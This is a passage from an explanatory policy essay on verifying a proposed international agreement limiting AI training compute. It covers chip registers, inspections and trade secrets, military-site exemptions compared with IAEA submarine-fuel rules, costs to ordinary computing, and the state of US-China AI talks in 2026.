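Scher and colleagues see this vulnerability as useful. They want chips gathered into fewer places partly because concentrated chips are easier to watch and, if necessary, disable, and they think the prospect of an attack would deter cheating. This makes sense if the main danger is a secret attempt to build superintelligence, but a government that fears an ordinary war more will see concentrated chips as an easy target for its enemies.

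Satellites can find the largest sites and newspapers report on them, so the register would mostly reveal clusters of a few hundred or a few thousand chips, which rivals might otherwise never locate. The United States and the Soviet Union shared similar lists under the START I treaty of 1991, exchanging coordinates and site diagrams for their declared strategic weapons and keeping the exchange classified. But each side had thousands of other warheads to deter an attack on any one site, and a small country with two data centres would not have that protection.

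### Trade secrets and military sites

Inspectors who can tell what a cluster is doing may learn how a company trains its models. The MIRI draft sets safeguards for inspectors who approve training runs and adds others for challenge inspections. Both the inspected country and the country that requested the challenge inspection must approve the inspectors, and the Council can order at most 20 such inspections a year in any one country unless it changes the limit.

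The weak point comes afterwards, because the Technical Body may not withhold anything from the United States or China. A Korean or French company's data would therefore be safe only if American and Chinese intelligence services did not use it commercially. Scher and colleagues included this rule because neither power would rely on an international body's judgement alone. The two governments could instead receive raw evidence only about each other and summaries about everyone else.

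Foreign inspection would also go far beyond what China or the United States now requires at home. The Indian Express' *Why China’s answer to frontier AI risk looks different from America’s* quotes the analyst Poe Zhao as saying China's rules give no independent evaluator a continuing role inside a laboratory. American companies have voluntarily promised such access but have not fully granted it.

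A state may believe that proving its compliance makes it less secure, a problem Harack and colleagues call the transparency-security tradeoff. Their trusted data centre is meant to reduce this problem by reporting only whether a check succeeded. That could protect commercial secrets if both sides trusted the equipment. It would help less at a military site, where the amount and timing of computing may themselves be secret.

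Paragraph 14 of the IAEA's model safeguards agreement, which appears in Iran's as Article 14, lets a state take nuclear material out of safeguards for a military purpose other than weapons, such as fuelling a submarine. The state informs the IAEA, promises not to use the material in a bomb, and agrees with the agency when safeguards will resume. It must keep the IAEA informed of the total quantity outside safeguards, but the IAEA has no power to approve the military activity and does not learn its classified details. No state had used the provision when Brazil and Australia, which both plan to operate nuclear-powered submarines, opened talks with the agency in the early 2020s.

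An AI agreement could copy the exemption for submarine fuel by letting a government move a stated number of chips into military sites that inspectors never entered. This would be much more dangerous, because a government would have to remove and process submarine fuel before making a bomb from it, while 10,000 H100-equivalents at a closed military site could finish a banned training run in 28 hours. The other side could use the registered number of chips to work out how quickly a banned run could finish, but not whether one had taken place.

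The MIRI draft has no such exemption. Under Article VII, the Technical Body may use lighter checks at sensitive sites, relying more on automated instruments and less on foreign inspectors. Scher and colleagues admit that armies and intelligence agencies may want no monitoring at all, and that other parties may consider special treatment unfair. The automated methods that would keep foreign inspectors out are also the least mature. A government would probably have to choose between letting inspectors into its most secret buildings and accepting a rule that its military sites hold fewer chips than the covered size. Most governments would refuse both if the limit were as low as 16 H100s.

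### Ordinary computing

Scher and colleagues concede that their agreement would mean giving up useful AI and the American lead, risking leaks, and imposing costs on industry and financial markets. They try to spare ordinary users by giving owners of small clusters remote access, exempting fields such as medicine, and letting parties trade ordinary advanced chips freely with each other.

Several provisions would still affect people with no interest in advanced AI. Parties are supposed to keep AI chips apart from other hardware, although Scher and colleagues note that data centres commonly mix them and that separating them might cost more than it saves inspectors. The Council could also cap the number of AI chips made each year. The restrictions on chip research would be the hardest to confine to AI, because a processor that multiplies matrices faster is better not only for training language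 models but also for forecasting the weather and rendering video games.

These burdens depend heavily on the limits. Under a cap on training of 10^27 FLOP, inspectors could leave most universities and small companies alone. Scher and colleagues chose much lower limits because they think that a mistake could kill everyone. Readers who find that unlikely will find the burdens too heavy, even with safeguards for hobbyists.

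### What Washington and Beijing are discussing

The two governments that would sit on the Council have begun to talk about AI, but not about declaring chips or training runs. They agreed in Beijing in May 2026 to launch an official dialogue, according to *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S* (2026), from Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy. In September, the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, proposed that each country notify the other of AI incidents serious enough to threaten national security.

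China did not publicly endorse the idea at the time, Khaama Press reported. US Trade Representative Jamieson Greer said that export controls on advanced chips and chipmaking equipment were not part of the proposed AI talks. Xi Jinping's visit to Washington later that month ended without a formal AI agreement, according to *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026).

The American summary of the visit announced a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", using the Trump administration's term for AI, and a channel for reporting incidents. War on the Rocks' *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (2026) describes these as confidence-building measures, voluntary steps that make rivals less likely to misread each other, and notes that they lack enforcement and verification. Incident reports also come after something has gone wrong, too late to serve as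 declarations before use.

On 16 November, VOA (2026) reported that the notification system was still not operational and that communication relied largely on direct contact between senior officials. Bessent had said that the two sides would use the coming talks in Shenzhen to work out how to warn each other of safety problems and share ways of testing advanced systems. The announced result of the meeting was an agreement that humans should stay involved in military decisions made with AI. Bessent said afterwards that the two countries' competition over AI would not affect this agreement, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. He added that the United States was tightening its limits on chips and remote access.

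The MIRI draft's path to a full agreement begins with a joint declaration by the two leaders on responsible AI, which is roughly where Shenzhen fits. The next stage would include secure channels between officials, advance notice of major training runs and yearly confidential reports on the location and size of each country's data centres. The incident channel, once it worked, would be part of that stage.

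Keeping chip controls out of the talks makes the later pieces of an agreement difficult. Under the MIRI draft, AI chip sales between parties are presumed to be allowed, so the United States would have to abandon most of its current controls on sales to China. If the controls stayed, China would have good reason to refuse a register, because it would be declaring its chips to a government that was trying to limit their number, and American officials could use the register to find smuggled chips. The United States has also been building a separate group. Just before Shenzhen, it and nine partners signed a declaration on protecting AI supply chains that includes joint action against the smuggling of AI technology. China's foreign ministry responded that it opposed closed and exclusive groupings.

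Advisers disagree about how much to ask for. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* cites Chris McGuire, a former Biden administration official, who wants a deal that would constrain China's AI development and place "modest constraints" on American capabilities. Brookings objects that this would turn the dialogue into an arms-control negotiation. It considers even agreed red lines on matters such as AI-enabled cyberattacks too much to hope for in the next phase. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* warns that worries about access, verification and security could derail any talks on AI safety. McGuire's aim is closer to what a verification agreement would need, but the record of 2026 supports his critics' view of what the two governments will accept soon.

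American and Chinese experts have gone somewhat further than officials, mostly on military questions. Brookings' *Advancing human control of military AI* (2026) presents an American view by Melanie Sisson of Brookings and a Chinese view by Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University. The Straits Times' *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* reports that Sisson wants only humans to be able to start AI-enabled cyberattacks on the other country's nuclear command systems. Jiang proposes a ban on AI independently deciding to use nuclear weapons, a shared definition of "meaningful human control" and a military hotline for AI incidents. Neither government has endorsed the proposals, which cover how armed forces use AI but not how it is developed.

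The hotline has a discouraging precedent in the existing military line, on which Chinese officials refused to take American calls when a Chinese balloon crossed the United States in February 2023. The China scholar Carla Freeman explains that nobody in the Chinese system wants to reply until the top leadership has decided on a response, which can take days or longer. But the MIRI draft gives a government 36 hours to acknowledge a concern and five days to explain itself.

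Perry World House's *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026) expresses doubt that states can rebuild treaty-based control of nuclear weapons now that there are three nuclear "peers" with unresolved disputes. It describes cooperation on AI in nuclear matters as more promising than cooperation in most other areas of AI. This is a reason to expect that the first binding rules on AI between Washington and Beijing, if any come, will cover nuclear command rather than data centres.

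Researchers outside government continue to work on verification. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (2026), a paper by Chinese and Western researchers published on 24 November 2026, discusses how the two countries could turn broad safety goals into claims that each could check. Shih, Song and colleagues distinguish verification through oversight, technical proofs and infrastructure, and report that some mechanisms are more mature than others. They write that arrangements both countries would accept still need research, testing and the involvement of officials and companies.
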